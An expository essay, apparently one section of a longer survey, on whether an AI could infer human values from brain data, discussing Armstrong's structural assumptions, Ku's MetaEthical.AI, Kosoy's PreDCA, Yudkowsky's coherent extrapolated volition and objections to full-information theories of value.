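In this model, the person's beliefs may be false, but what she expects after a clip must depend only on its last state, and she must use the same picture of the world for every clip. If she learns something from a clip, such as that the grid doesn't wrap after all, the model no longer fits. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending it to people who are uncertain and update their beliefs.

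The theorem also requires her to believe that the events in a clip don't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. This is a strong condition outside a game, since someone who compares a fatal accident with a narrow escape doesn't expect both to lead to the same long-run future.

She must also divide the world into the same states as the AI does. Van Roy warns that people may keep track of things the AI doesn't record, such as the company at the well. He recommends that an AI keep asking people what they want while it acts, especially when a mistake would be serious. In his example, the genie who granted King Midas's wish could have asked the king whether he wanted his food to turn to gold.

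In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead change how people answer. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, including comparisons.) They showed participants each clip's total reward or regret, trained them to judge by one of these, or reworded the question. Both showing the numbers and training people brought their choices close to those the intended model predicts. Rewording helped only in some cases. When participants had to apply their training to a new game, their answers no longer fitted one of the two models at all, perhaps because the task was too tiring.

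The aim was to change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves, which is sensible if the designers know what people are trying to achieve. But the designers can show people the numbers only if they already know the reward function, and because the training worked, people's answers partly reflect the instructions they were given. Someone asked to compare two lottery clips might choose the one in which the man wins, or might judge both purchases equally foolish. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

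Nesov's AI could not rely on finding such comparisons in the record of human behaviour, because nobody at a real well gets to choose between having walked the last step and having waited at the water. An experimenter has to ask which the person prefers, and the AI has to treat the answer as a report of what the person wants. With such answers, Marklund and Van Roy can recover people's goals even when those people are wrong about the world.

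## Reading goals from the workings of the brain

Nesov's AI cannot question anyone, but it can examine the whole brain, so it can see how a person reaches a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about policies and leaves that process out.

### Black boxes, white boxes and labels

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy, which is what it will do in any circumstances. White-box knowledge adds the agent's algorithm, including what its parts are, what each one computes and where it sends the result. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that show which part holds the agent's beliefs and which holds its preferences. Adding these labels is like restoring meaningful names to a program in which every name had been replaced with random letters.

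People have some black-box and some structured white-box access to one another. When a speaker freezes on stage, the audience sees only the behaviour, but uses its own idea of how minds work to supply the label "fear". An AI with all the physical facts has a complete white box but lacks such labels. It doesn't have to guess the algorithm from behaviour, though Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for that step anyway.

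Suppose a simple animal feeds at one of two sites. Part A of its brain holds 0.8 for the left-hand site and 0.3 for the right-hand site. Part B holds 0.5 for the left and 0.9 for the right. A third part multiplies the two numbers for each site and sends the animal to the site with the higher product, in this case the left (0.40 against 0.27). A could hold the animal's estimate of its chance of finding food at each site and B how much it likes the food there, or A could hold the likings and B the chances. The wiring would look the same either way. An AI that could guarantee food at one site should stock the right-hand site on the first reading and the left-hand site on the second.

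The AI could also treat A and B as only passing on what the animal sees, and the rest of the brain as the part that chooses. This is the theorem's indifferent planner, applied to the brain. Its description is short because it doesn't have to specify where one part ends and the next begins. If the AI instead counts almost everything as preferences, it gets the greedy planner. Armstrong concludes that simplicity fails at this step even when the observer insists on the correct wiring diagram.

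Armstrong would fill the gap with "structural assumptions" about beliefs and preferences. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. If A changes after every visit and B stays nearly the same for a year, A probably holds the beliefs. This rule isn't specific to humans, which favours Nesov's original hope, but it has obvious exceptions. Most people's belief that the floor will hold them lasts a lifetime, while an appetite for salt can disappear during a meal. Other assumptions on Armstrong's list are specific to people, such as that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises. He thinks somebody has to supply all these assumptions, because observation alone can reveal only the white box.

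### Does the brain have a part for goals?

The labels might be easy to find if the brain keeps its goals in one place and its planning in another. One reader argued this to Armstrong using the example of a hockey match. When the teams switch ends for the second period, a description that separates what a team is trying to do from how it plays needs only one small change, while a description without that separation has to account for every movement again. Reusable parts make a program shorter, so a search for short descriptions should find the separation by itself.

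Armstrong replied that the way of dividing a brain that gives the shortest description is unlikely to be the best way to separate preferences from everything else. People find the second division simple because they already have a theory of mind. But he also said that the question is worth investigating empirically. In his optimistic scenario, an AI needs only a few structural assumptions to sort a brain into plausible parts. In his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples won't enable an AI to separate them.

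The hockey example gives good reason to expect that a brain stores some of its aims separately, since doing so helps anything that must pursue a changing target. But the aim that changes between periods, which net to shoot at, is only a means. What a player wants from the game, such as money or his father's approval, stays the same when the teams switch ends, so the switch doesn't help to locate it in the brain.

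Another reader wondered whether preferences are in the algorithm at all. They might be a function of many parts of the brain that only an observer calculates, just as no organ computes a person's body mass index. Armstrong's example of an agent driven by instinct is a baby turtle, which crawls towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. An AI could map every neuron in the turtle without finding one that represents the sea. Humans plan much more than turtles do, but they also have instincts, and no one has shown which of their wants are stored in the brain and which are only an observer's interpretation.

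### MetaEthical.AI

In the MetaEthical.AI project, June Ku has tried to specify every step in deriving an ideal utility function from a brain. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. The model includes each brain's possible states and how they lead to one another.

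The AI first looks for a "decision algorithm" that the brain implements, which describes it in terms of degrees of belief and preferences. This requires a translation f from brain states to states of the decision algorithm. For any brain state b, two routes must lead to the same result:

f(what the brain does next from b) = what the algorithm does next from f(b).

The AI can let the physics run and then translate, or translate first and then let the algorithm run, and the two results should match. This requirement rules out arbitrary labels that don't follow the brain's causal workings, but both readings of the foraging animal meet it. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) lists the further criteria Ku adds to address this. The decision algorithm should greatly compress the description of how the brain changes. Its degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability,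 its choices should serve its goals, and it should explain as much of the brain as possible.

These criteria might settle what the animal wants. If the numbers in A change after each visit as probability theory requires, A is the better candidate for belief. The criteria also count against Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, because goals explain none of the indifferent planner's behaviour and the anti-greedy planner's choices defeat its own goals. But these results depend mostly on the rationality criterion, much as Lewis relied on charity, and compression alone could not produce them.

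Ku also has to say what the beliefs and desires are about. In Ku's account, the simplest ones refer to the person's own sensations, and the contents of others are built from these by logic and causal reasoning, for example "the cause of this sensation and that one". In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart* (2021), a reader objected that a thermostat's goal depends on what lies outside it, since the same metal strip closes the same switch whether the switch starts a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that a system this simple refers only to its own sensory state, and that people can refer to outside things because they reason about causes.

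The reader then asked Ku to imagine an observer who could predict every particle in a brain. This observer wouldn't need to attribute beliefs and wants to the brain, which raises the question of for whom doing so gives a better explanation. Ku's criteria give a partial answer, because an algorithm can compress a brain's workings whether or not anybody needs the compressed version. But the criteria give the AI no reason to prefer this description to a more detailed one, and Ku supplies that preference.

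The next step is to find the person's higher-order preferences, meaning their preferences about what to value and how to decide. The dieter, for instance, may have decided that her midnight cravings shouldn't count. Ku defines a person's rational utility function as the one their brain would reach if it made such decisions better, without unrelated changes to its values. Ku once hoped to extract the person's standards directly from the brain and apply them, but came to think brains are too messy for that.

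Instead, the AI simulates all the ways the person might continue. It weights each continuation by how well its decisions about values satisfy the person's own standards, how far it avoids other changes in values, and how likely it is. Ku calls the second criterion agential identity. Suppose that in one continuation the lottery player thinks hard about his reasons and quits, and in another a year of advertising makes him play every day. If the AI scores the first continuation 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on the three criteria, in that order, and the second 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, then multiplying the scores gives weights of 0.072 and 0.02. The first continuation counts 3.6 times as much, although it is only a fifth as likely. The AI then merges the continuations into one utility function for him using a social welfare function, which is a rule for combining the preferences of several parties. It uses such a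 rule again to combine his utility function with other people's.

This gives the AI a reason to call one change an improvement and another damage, which the message-length rule could not do. A reader of the outline asked how Ku would tell a distortion from a value, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. That answer is clear, but it works only if the AI has identified those criteria correctly, and the AI found them with the same translation f that it used for everything else.

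Ku is officially neutral about what people's higher-order standards are and leaves the AI to find them, but the design still makes many assumptions. Someone has already identified the adult human brains in the causal model and chosen the terms in which the model describes the world. The designer has also decided that the AI should see minds as rational where it can, and has chosen how to trade rationality against compression, how heavily to weight agential identity, and which social welfare function to use. Only the identification of the brains is explicitly about humans. If the other assumptions are right for all minds, MetaEthical.AI needs little information about humans beyond which brains to examine.

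Ku describes the theory as "developed and programmed", and a program does exist, written in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. When Ku introduced it, about 42 per cent of its procedures had an automated test, generally the easier ones. Ku says that Kolmogorov complexity is the only part no computer could calculate, and that a finite approximation could replace it. But the code is written for an infinitely powerful machine and needs causal models as input that nobody has, so it has never produced a utility function for a real brain.

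Writing the theory out so exactly makes its mistakes easier to find. One reader noticed that the social welfare function could rank outcomes but not compare a middling outcome with a 50-50 gamble between the best and the worst. Ku agreed that the function would have to rank gambles as well.

### PreDCA and the agent at the keyboard

Ku's AI is given the brains. In 2022, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a way for an AI to find the agents itself. It relies on Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, which describes how an AI could reason about the universe without treating its own position as special.

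With one tool in this theory, an AI can work out which programs are running in a universe, given a hypothesis about that universe. The AI supposes first that a program outputs 0 and then that it outputs 1. If a robot would move left in one case and right in the other, the program is running somewhere in that universe. A brain also counts as running a program, so the tool could pick out a person from the physical facts.

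A second tool tests whether a program is an agent and what it wants. In simplified form, each candidate utility function U gets the score

log₂(1/P) − K(U),

where P is the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well by U as the program does, and K(U) is the length of U's description. The first term is Yudkowsky's optimisation power in bits, applied to policies instead of outcomes.

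For example, suppose a basket holds 20 items, four of them red, and someone takes out the red ones in this order: apple, pomegranate, strawberry, tomato. Only one random sequence in 116,280 matches this one, so a wish for exactly this sequence gets 16.8 bits. But stating the sequence takes about as many bits, so its final score is close to zero. A wish for red things gets 12.2 bits, because one sequence in 4,845 satisfies it. If it takes 5 bits to state, its final score is 7.2, which is higher than the score for the exact sequence.

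Kosoy doesn't require people to be perfect agents, and hopes that an agent's mistakes will only make its utility function somewhat ambiguous. The dieter is a harder case. Over 30 days she makes 60 choices and keeps to her diet in half of them. A policy of tossing a coin each time has a better than even chance of doing at least as well, so the diet scores less than one bit. A wish to refuse cake at noon and eat it at midnight scores 60 bits and takes only slightly longer to state, so the AI would conclude that she likes cake at midnight.

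Her full policy might correct this if, at noon, she would give the cake away so that none was left at midnight. Kosoy suggests resolving any remaining ambiguity arbitrarily or with a cautious rule. The cautious rule seems much safer, because an arbitrary choice between these two utility functions would decide whether the AI hid the cake or served it.

Kosoy's test does use some facts about mechanism. In this framework, an agent can do part of its thinking on an imagined external computer, and its policy includes what it computes there. These computations are a little like conscious thought, and Kosoy requires them to take place physically too. Two people who make the same movements could then count as different agents if they think differently. But the AI still needs the right account of which physical events carry out which computations.

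To find its user, the AI starts with its "precursors", the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, and perhaps a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable or a distant civilisation that could have invaded Earth. The AI then looks for the precursor with which it has the tightest loop of cause and effect. A person at the keyboard sees each symbol the AI prints and can respond within seconds, while the aliens would need years. The AI infers the user's utility function from what the user was like before it was switched on, so it gains nothing by changing the user afterwards.

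Kosoy first expected the AI to also need a rough model of humans based on neuroscience. The model would help to exclude other creatures, as well as hypotheses in which the AI's whole world is a simulation run by somebody posing as the user. In a later exchange with a critic, Kosoy no longer thought the model necessary. The AI would instead treat any agent within a set distance in the loop as a user, and discard every hypothesis with no user or more than one.

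If this works, PreDCA comes closer than any of the other proposals to what Nesov hoped for in early 2008. "The agent closest to this machine" can be defined without mentioning humans, so the designers only have to make sure that a human is sitting there and that everyone else stays away. If two people read the same screen, the AI might discard the true hypothesis. Even a perfect method of picking out the right person would not solve the dieter's problem.

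The critic also doubted that the first tool detects running programs. One program might search for a contradiction in a set of axioms while another searches for a proof that there is none. If either succeeds, the other must fail, so the physical traces of one carry information about both. Kosoy replied that a real human also produces many other outputs, which the AI would look for too. This seems a good answer for people, though it depends on mathematics that was still unfinished. PreDCA is an outline built on that mathematics, and Kosoy hoped to replace its informal arguments with theorems.

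### Armstrong's constructed utility function

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed constructing a utility function for a particular person at a particular time, using rules that the designers choose openly, rather than expecting an AI to discover one in the brain. It would be built from "partial preferences", which are comparisons that people make in their mental models by changing one thing and holding the rest constant, such as "I wish I was rich rather than poor". Armstrong says that treating these as the person's preferences is a normative assumption, and that "the universe does not compel us" to make it. The assumption gets around the theorem because mental models are features of the brain, not of behaviour.

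The AI still has to work out how the neurons represent "I" and "rich". Armstrong suggests that a variable in the brain may stand for wealth if its state helps to predict how much money the person has. The designers would have to limit how complicated such variables can be, because without a limit the AI could find one that matches almost anything.

At any moment a person has only a few of these comparisons in mind, so the AI works out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions, perhaps millions of them. Armstrong insists on short questions because a long conversation can create preferences that the person didn't have before. He would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar ideas may no longer apply.

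The AI then groups similar preferences, extends each group to cover all possible worlds, and adds them up, weighted by how strongly the person holds them. Preferences about preferences can change the weights. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes this as sorting the preferences into levels and combining them from the top down, where each level can alter the procedure for the next. Suppose the lottery player's enjoyment of the daydream has a weight of 2 and his wish to keep his two dollars has a weight of 1. Buying the ticket then has a net score of 1. If he also wants to be someone who doesn't gamble, and this reduces the weight of the daydream to 0.5, the net score falls to -0.5.

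The process is meant to remove false beliefs. In Armstrong's example, someone wants to date a particular person because they think the relationship would make them happy and respected. The AI records happiness and respect as their preferences, and steers them away from the relationship if they are wrong about its effects.

Armstrong also treats preferences about one's own identity separately from preferences about the world, because they seem more fragile. He argues that the result should be adequate rather than elegant, since an elegant theory might leave out things people care about. His approach is nearly the opposite of searching for a simple utility function beneath the facts. It also makes the source of the human-specific information more explicit than a general principle that works only because its author had humans in mind.

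One reader of the agenda objected that they valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. They doubted that machine learning could extend that preference to all possible worlds. Armstrong agreed that the methods of the time could not do this, and thought the difficulty was working out what the person's concepts refer to. Another reader argued that preferences exist only in a model of a human, so an AI that has chosen its model has no further "actual preferences" to check it against. Armstrong preferred to say that people lack consistent preferences and that the AI should look for a good approximation. On either view, the choice of model partly determines what the person turns out to want.

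The agenda is a plan rather than a program. Armstrong estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that this route leads to a safe AI. He saw many gaps in the details but no large conceptual ones. He warned that the organisers of the Dartmouth conference could have said the same in the 1950s, when they planned to make great progress on AI in one summer.

### One brain with two sets of wants

*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), by the computer engineer Wei Dai, presents a test case for extracting preferences from a brain. It describes an unconscious "master" that monitors the conscious "slave" and influences what it wants. Suppose a man sincerely wants to help strangers, but an unconscious process that serves his reputation strengthens this wish when his neighbours are watching and weakens it when they aren't. An AI that knew this would still have to decide whose preferences to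 extract.

The AI could treat the man as a single agent. His goal would then appear to be reputation, with kindness as one way of getting it, which would probably appal him. It could consider only his conscious preferences, but Dai points out that these are unstable, so the result would depend on when and in what circumstances the AI examined them. Or it could find a compromise between the two. Dai thought this came closest to Robin Hanson's view, although he wasn't sure he understood the reason for it.

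The proposals above might well disagree about this man. Ku's decision algorithm should explain as much of the brain as possible, which favours including the unconscious process, but the man's higher-order standards are probably conscious. Kosoy's test might count the man, the master and the slave as three agents, all equally close to the keyboard. Armstrong would let unconscious reactions count as partial preferences, which the person's other preferences could adjust. For example, someone afraid of flying may well want to lose that fear, though few people want to lose their instinctive fear of touching fire. If the man disowned his concern for reputation, Armstrong's method would give that concern less weight.

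*Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* suggests that conscious and unconscious goals usually differ because a person's goals differ from the "goals" of their genes, or because some goals mattered more to our ancestors than they do today. This is a reason to side with the conscious part, since hardly anyone's main goal is to spread their genes. But evolution also produced much of what people love. One critic of such models accepted that much of the mind is unconscious and objected only to splitting it into two systems. If the critic is right, Dai's three options are too few, because the AI would also have to decide how many agents the mind contains.

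Researchers are still looking for a theory of agents whose parts disagree. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, written at the MATS training programme for alignment researchers, builds on the idea that inconsistent preferences may protect an agent from cheating its own internal rewards. That would be a reason not to treat every conflict in the brain as a fault. The post does not yet have the right mathematics for such a theory.

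In the discussion under Dai's post, Mitchell Porter objected that a physical description of the world contains no preferences, so ascribing them is always a matter of interpretation. One reply was that we know how to build a machine with a given utility function, so we could go through every possible machine of this kind and see which one matches a person. But no person would match a cleanly designed machine, so one would have to include flawed machines and then decide which of their features counted as flaws.

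Another commenter suggested finding the part of the agent that predicts the world and setting its beliefs to the truth. An observer would then compare what happens with and without the agent. If the difference looks like the pursuit of some state of the world, the agent wants that state. This would distinguish the two lottery players who buy the same tickets. The man who had overrated his chances would buy fewer once he knew the odds, while the man who enjoys the game would presumably carry on. The commenter said the observer should also consider what the agent would do with better tools, because a man alone in a forest pursues much less than he would with machinery.

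The AI must know which numbers represent the animal's beliefs and which represent its desires before it can use this method to learn what the animal wants. Suppose the true chance of food at each site is 0.5. If the AI sets both numbers in A to 0.5, the animal goes right, by 0.45 to 0.25. If it sets both numbers in B to 0.5, the animal goes left, by 0.40 to 0.15.

People's beliefs may also be part of what they want. Ricky Loynd argued in 2007 that most human goals contain beliefs and expectations. If an AI stripped all of these away, only biological drives would be left. But when somebody dies, we grieve for their memories, hopes and beliefs, including the mistaken ones, rather than for drives that an identical twin might share. This is a strong objection to replacing everything a person believes, but a weaker one to correcting their beliefs about the odds of a lottery.

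A further objection was that, on one interpretation, a person's starting probabilities express how much they care about different possible worlds. An AI could still correct a miscalculation, but replacing those probabilities with "the truth" would change the person's values. Another commenter doubted that the AI should look for a separation between beliefs and desires in the person. The commenter thought that if anyone could make that separation precise, it would be in the procedure for making a person wiser and better.

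## Choosing the direction of idealisation

Even if an AI has separated the lottery player's beliefs from his desires and knows everything he wants today, it still has to work out what he would want on reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky tried to define this for humanity as a whole. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is box B even though his decision is box A.

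One fact is enough to find Fred's volition here. For harder questions, the AI would predict what people would want if they were changed in several ways. Yudkowsky lists the changes in one sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains it clause by clause.

### The clauses of the definition

The AI should ask what people would want if they "knew more". Fred would then lose his false belief about the box, and the lottery player would know his odds. The AI should also ask what people would want if they "thought faster", which covers thinking longer and more cleverly. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

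The next clause concerns what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. It therefore leaves the killing out of his volition. It could also leave out the dieter's midnight cravings if she wishes she didn't have them.

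The idealised versions of people should also have "grown up farther together". Nobody develops their values alone, so the AI has to model how people would influence one another.

The other clauses concern what the AI does with the results. Where humanity's possible futures diverge, it should leave the options open. Where people's wishes conflict, it should act on the extrapolated wishes that cohere, meaning those that many people strongly share and few strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. Finally, the AI should extrapolate and interpret people's wishes as they would want it to. For example, it checks whether Fred wants his hatred to count before working out what he wants. It may also rewrite or replace its whole procedure if people would prefer another.

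Yudkowsky expected people to disagree less as they learned more. He thought their wishes might cohere despite the remaining disagreement, because the wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while those of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But hatreds cancel only if they are about equally strong. He also accepted as "a real possibility" that 80 per cent of humanity might be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to rule this out in advance, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone.

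Yudkowsky describes the AI's uncertainty about a person's volition with three quantities. Spread measures how unpredictable the volition is, as when the person has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle measures how self-contradictory it is, as when the person would complain whether or not he got the banana. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with a short-distance volition, need years of education to accept a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

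All three should weaken the AI's reasons for action much faster than its reasons for prevention. Suppose it is 80 per cent likely that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI shouldn't urge people to eat cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Yudkowsky soon doubted that rules like this one belonged in the starting procedure, because requiring wide agreement makes it hard to agree on better rules.

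If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should call a programmer or shut down. It must not guess, because humanity may not want anything coherent. The designers could then try another version of the procedure, though Yudkowsky would allow them only about three tries. Choosing among three versions would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂3) of influence over the future. A "Last Judge" might also look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

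### Why the AI should look at people

Yudkowsky's July 2008 post *The Meaning of Right* explains why he would not give an AI a list of values. Pressing a button may be right because it stops a train before it hits a child, but we can't explain in the same way why the child should live. He takes "right" to stand for a huge computation that people use to judge outcomes. It checks whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them.

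People can use this computation without being able to write it down. Similarly, someone might see that groups of 17 and 2 objects have something in common without knowing that both numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. If human values had 245 components and the designers wrote ten rules that captured ten of them perfectly, the AI would still ignore the other 235.

The alternative is to point the AI at "those humans over there" and have it find the computation in them. *[SEQ RERUN] Mirrors and Paintings* summarises Yudkowsky's August 2008 post on this idea as a proposal to have a computer deduce morality from human brains. He wanted the AI to start from the brains because people are bad at guessing their own morals.

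The AI must also look at the right version of those brains. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky quotes a summary of his view suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky thought this missed that killing would still not be right if a pill made him want to kill people, because "right" refers to a fixed computation and not to whatever his brain happens to want later. An AI that serves this fixed computation gains nothing by changing what people want, and neither does Kosoy's PreDCA.

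One reader objected that everyone who says "right" refers to their own computation, and that these computations may differ. Yudkowsky hopes they overlap a great deal among people with typical brains. For example, if three people find a pie, the idea of equal shares will probably occur to all of them. But he expects no argument to move a mind that wants only paperclips, because what counts as a good argument is also part of the computation. A mind without human standards of argument would have no reason to adopt them merely because it had all the facts, so the AI in Nesov's question needs the pointer as well as the facts.

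About 106 bits would be enough to point an AI with a good catalogue at humanity, whereas a description of human values might need millions. Picking out one star from 10²⁴, a generous estimate for the number in the observable universe, takes about 80 bits. Picking one of the Sun's eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one of roughly 8 million species on Earth takes another 23.

But those bits don't settle who counts. An AI that recognised humans by their DNA would include corpses and cell cultures. Yudkowsky worries about infants, because a six-month-old's volition might not include growing into an ordinary adult. He would start with the billions of people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, but this leaves open which humans get to decide.

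The 106 bits also don't specify what the AI should learn from the people they pick out. A commenter on the summary of *Mirrors and Paintings* proposed pointing the AI at violent people and telling it not to do what they do. Another replied that everyone who has committed genocide also breathed, so the instruction would rule out breathing. He added that, since evil people have not used fusion bombs in war, the AI should presumably use them liberally. He suggested telling the AI to find out how those people differ from people in general and to avoid that. This instruction is better, but only because it adds a comparison with people in general, which pointing at violent people didn't supply.

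### Starting from the foothills

Coherent extrapolated volition points to people's volitions and uses clauses such as "knew more" and "thought faster" to specify how to idealise them. When asked why the AI should not simply look for the wisest volitions, Yudkowsky replied that it could not know which ones were wise without first looking at people's own judgements of wisdom. You can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, and then how that wiser self would define it, whereas it makes no sense to ask how you would define the made-up word "flongy" if you were flongier. The extrapolation has to start from your current self and proceed in steps.

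"Knowing more" and "thinking faster" set the initial direction, and Nesov doubted that anyone could begin without at least a rough one. People understand these phrases easily, but they are much less clear as instructions for changing a brain. For example, a man who memorises every past lottery draw knows more, but this may not help him decide whether to keep playing. A furious man who thinks ten times as fast may only find more reasons for his anger.

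Nesov also pointed out that it may be unclear whether to improve the agent or the surroundings. In Fred's case, the AI could tell him that the diamond is in box B, or it could move the diamond to box A. Either way he ends up with a true belief and gets what he wanted, and Yudkowsky lists both among the ways one might help Fred. But to extrapolate Fred's volition, the AI has to change its model of Fred and leave the boxes as they are, so somebody has to tell it which part of the world is Fred.

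Yudkowsky agrees that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He is more hopeful than Nesov about starting with a rough procedure, because a decent one could ask people what a better one would be. But he grants that different reasonable starting points may lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and he can accept this as long as all of them are good places to live. That is sensible for someone choosing among good futures, but it means giving up the idea that the facts contain one idealised utility function for the AI to find.

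### Learning first or reflecting first

Even with the same facts and the same way of reflecting, the result can depend on whether a person learns the facts or reflects first. A young man in a fishing village wants to stay near his family, with a weight of 6, and to travel, with a weight of 5. Learning what travel is like would make his wish to travel 40 per cent stronger. He also dislikes feeling torn, so when he reflects, he halves the weight of whichever wish matters less to him.

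If he learns first, travel rises to 7 and overtakes family, so he halves family when he reflects. If he reflects first, he halves travel to 2.5, and learning then raises it only to 3.5.

| Order | Family | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Learns, then reflects | 3 | 7 |
| Reflects, then learns | 6 | 3.5 |

He leaves in one case and stays in the other. Both versions of him know the same facts and neither has a false belief, yet further reflection would drive them further apart. After another round, the first has weights of 1.5 and 7, and the second has 6 and 1.75. Each would probably approve of the path he took.

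Yudkowsky's measure of spread doesn't quite cover this case, because both paths are entirely predictable. He would let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced nothing coherent, but here either order gives a clear answer. The AI could leave both options open and wait for the man to decide, which seems the best policy for a helpful machine in a village. But the AI influences which man he becomes whether or not it tells him about travel today.

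An obvious remedy is to finish all the learning before any reflection. Suppose he also learns how lonely his parents would be without him, which makes his wish to stay 50% stronger. With both facts, family has a weight of 9 and travel has a weight of 7. Reflection then leaves family at 9 and lowers travel to 3.5, so he stays. The answer no longer depends on which fact he learned first.

### Objections to full information

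Philosophers call accounts like this full-information theories. On these theories, what is good for a person is what they would want if they had complete and vivid knowledge of the lives open to them. Ord's summary is a theory of the same kind, but about what a person should do.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that one mind may not be able to hold all this knowledge. To judge a life fairly, a person may need to know what it is like to live it. But someone who has lived in ten cities can't also know what it is like never to have imagined leaving his village. If he tries out the lives in turn, the earlier ones affect how he experiences the later ones, so the order matters again. Perhaps he could forget each life before starting the next and regain all the memories at the end. He would then have many verdicts, reached by different standards, and no obvious way to combine them.

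Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed version of a person may also have too little authority over the ordinary one. To appreciate an explorer's life, the fisherman might need an explorer's temperament. Once he has it, his preference for exploring reflects the man he has become, and is perhaps weak evidence of what is good for the original fisherman.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values* focuses on the choice between idealisations. A person can be idealised in many ways, and the results can conflict. The person's own attitudes might favour one idealisation, but those attitudes can also conflict or change. Carlsmith suspects that at some point people have to decide who to become, because there is no further fact to discover.

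Some of these objections have good replies. The AI need not combine every life in a single mind. It could model many partly informed versions of the fisherman and let them negotiate, though it would then need a rule for the negotiation, just as Ku's procedure needs one for merging a person's possible continuations. Rosati's worry is weaker when idealisation changes the person only slightly. Fred loses none of his personality when he learns which box holds the diamond, and he would accept the correction at once. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the more distant selves mostly have the power to warn, and they could use it well even if their tastes had become strange.

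Carlsmith's objection is harder to answer. It seems wise for a person to treat idealised versions of himself as advisers, listen to several and then make up his own mind. But Nesov asked for a utility function that an AI could compute, and an AI that computes only the advice still has to wait for the person's decision.

### Values that do not share a scale

The fisherman's two weights were on the same scale, so he could always say which wish was stronger. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that people's values always share a scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good.

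Suppose staying also brought in another 1,000 dollars a year. If the two options had been exactly equal, the person would now prefer to stay, but they may be as undecided as before. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the two original options the same number and staying with the extra money a higher one, which would rank it above moving.

One could instead score each option separately for freedom and security. Staying might score (9, 2), staying with more money (9, 3) and moving (2, 9). One option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both counts and higher on one. Staying with more money is then better than staying without it, but neither is better or worse than moving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. They conclude that utility functions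 are at best approximate.

They also argue that preferences are not basic. In their model, a person evaluates the options using concepts such as honesty or beauty, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. The weighing can depend on context. A record of only the resulting preferences would show that someone chose to stay but not why, and an AI relying on it could easily misjudge what that person would say about a new option.

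Some alignment researchers respond to the claim that people have no true utility function by arguing that one could in principle list every course of action, rank them all and pick a utility function for which the best one is optimal. This works if a complete ranking exists, but the emigrant's case gives reason to doubt that it does. "Best" also needs a standard, and another researcher in the same exchange complained that he did not know how to specify it without further value judgements.

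Reflection might fill the gap, and after a year's thought the emigrant may have settled on freedom. But like the fisherman, the same person might have settled on security if the year had gone differently. The AI would then have computed an effect of that year rather than a trade-off the person already had. It could still recover a partial ranking, since a country with neither freedom nor security is worse than both alternatives however the person reflects. For many people, a partial ranking may be the most an AI could honestly report.

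Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop searching for one utility function and have each AI follow standards that people have agreed on for its role, such as those of a good assistant. This is a sensible way to design useful systems, but it doesn't answer Nesov's question, because people have to negotiate the standards and nobody expects an AI to infer them from the physical facts.

### Options that nobody has a concept for

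A powerful AI could also create options that people cannot describe. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of paperclips or solar systems. Fred would still not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, because that would destroy him, his family and the forest. His present wishes are enough to rule out that option even though he cannot describe it.

They are less helpful for recognising a good option. One thought experiment imagines humans who exist to serve ants. If the humans do this well, they never develop science. An ant wants nothing that would give it a reason to favour science, and an ant that could appreciate science would hardly be an ant any more. People may be in the same position with some things that a much more capable mind could offer them.

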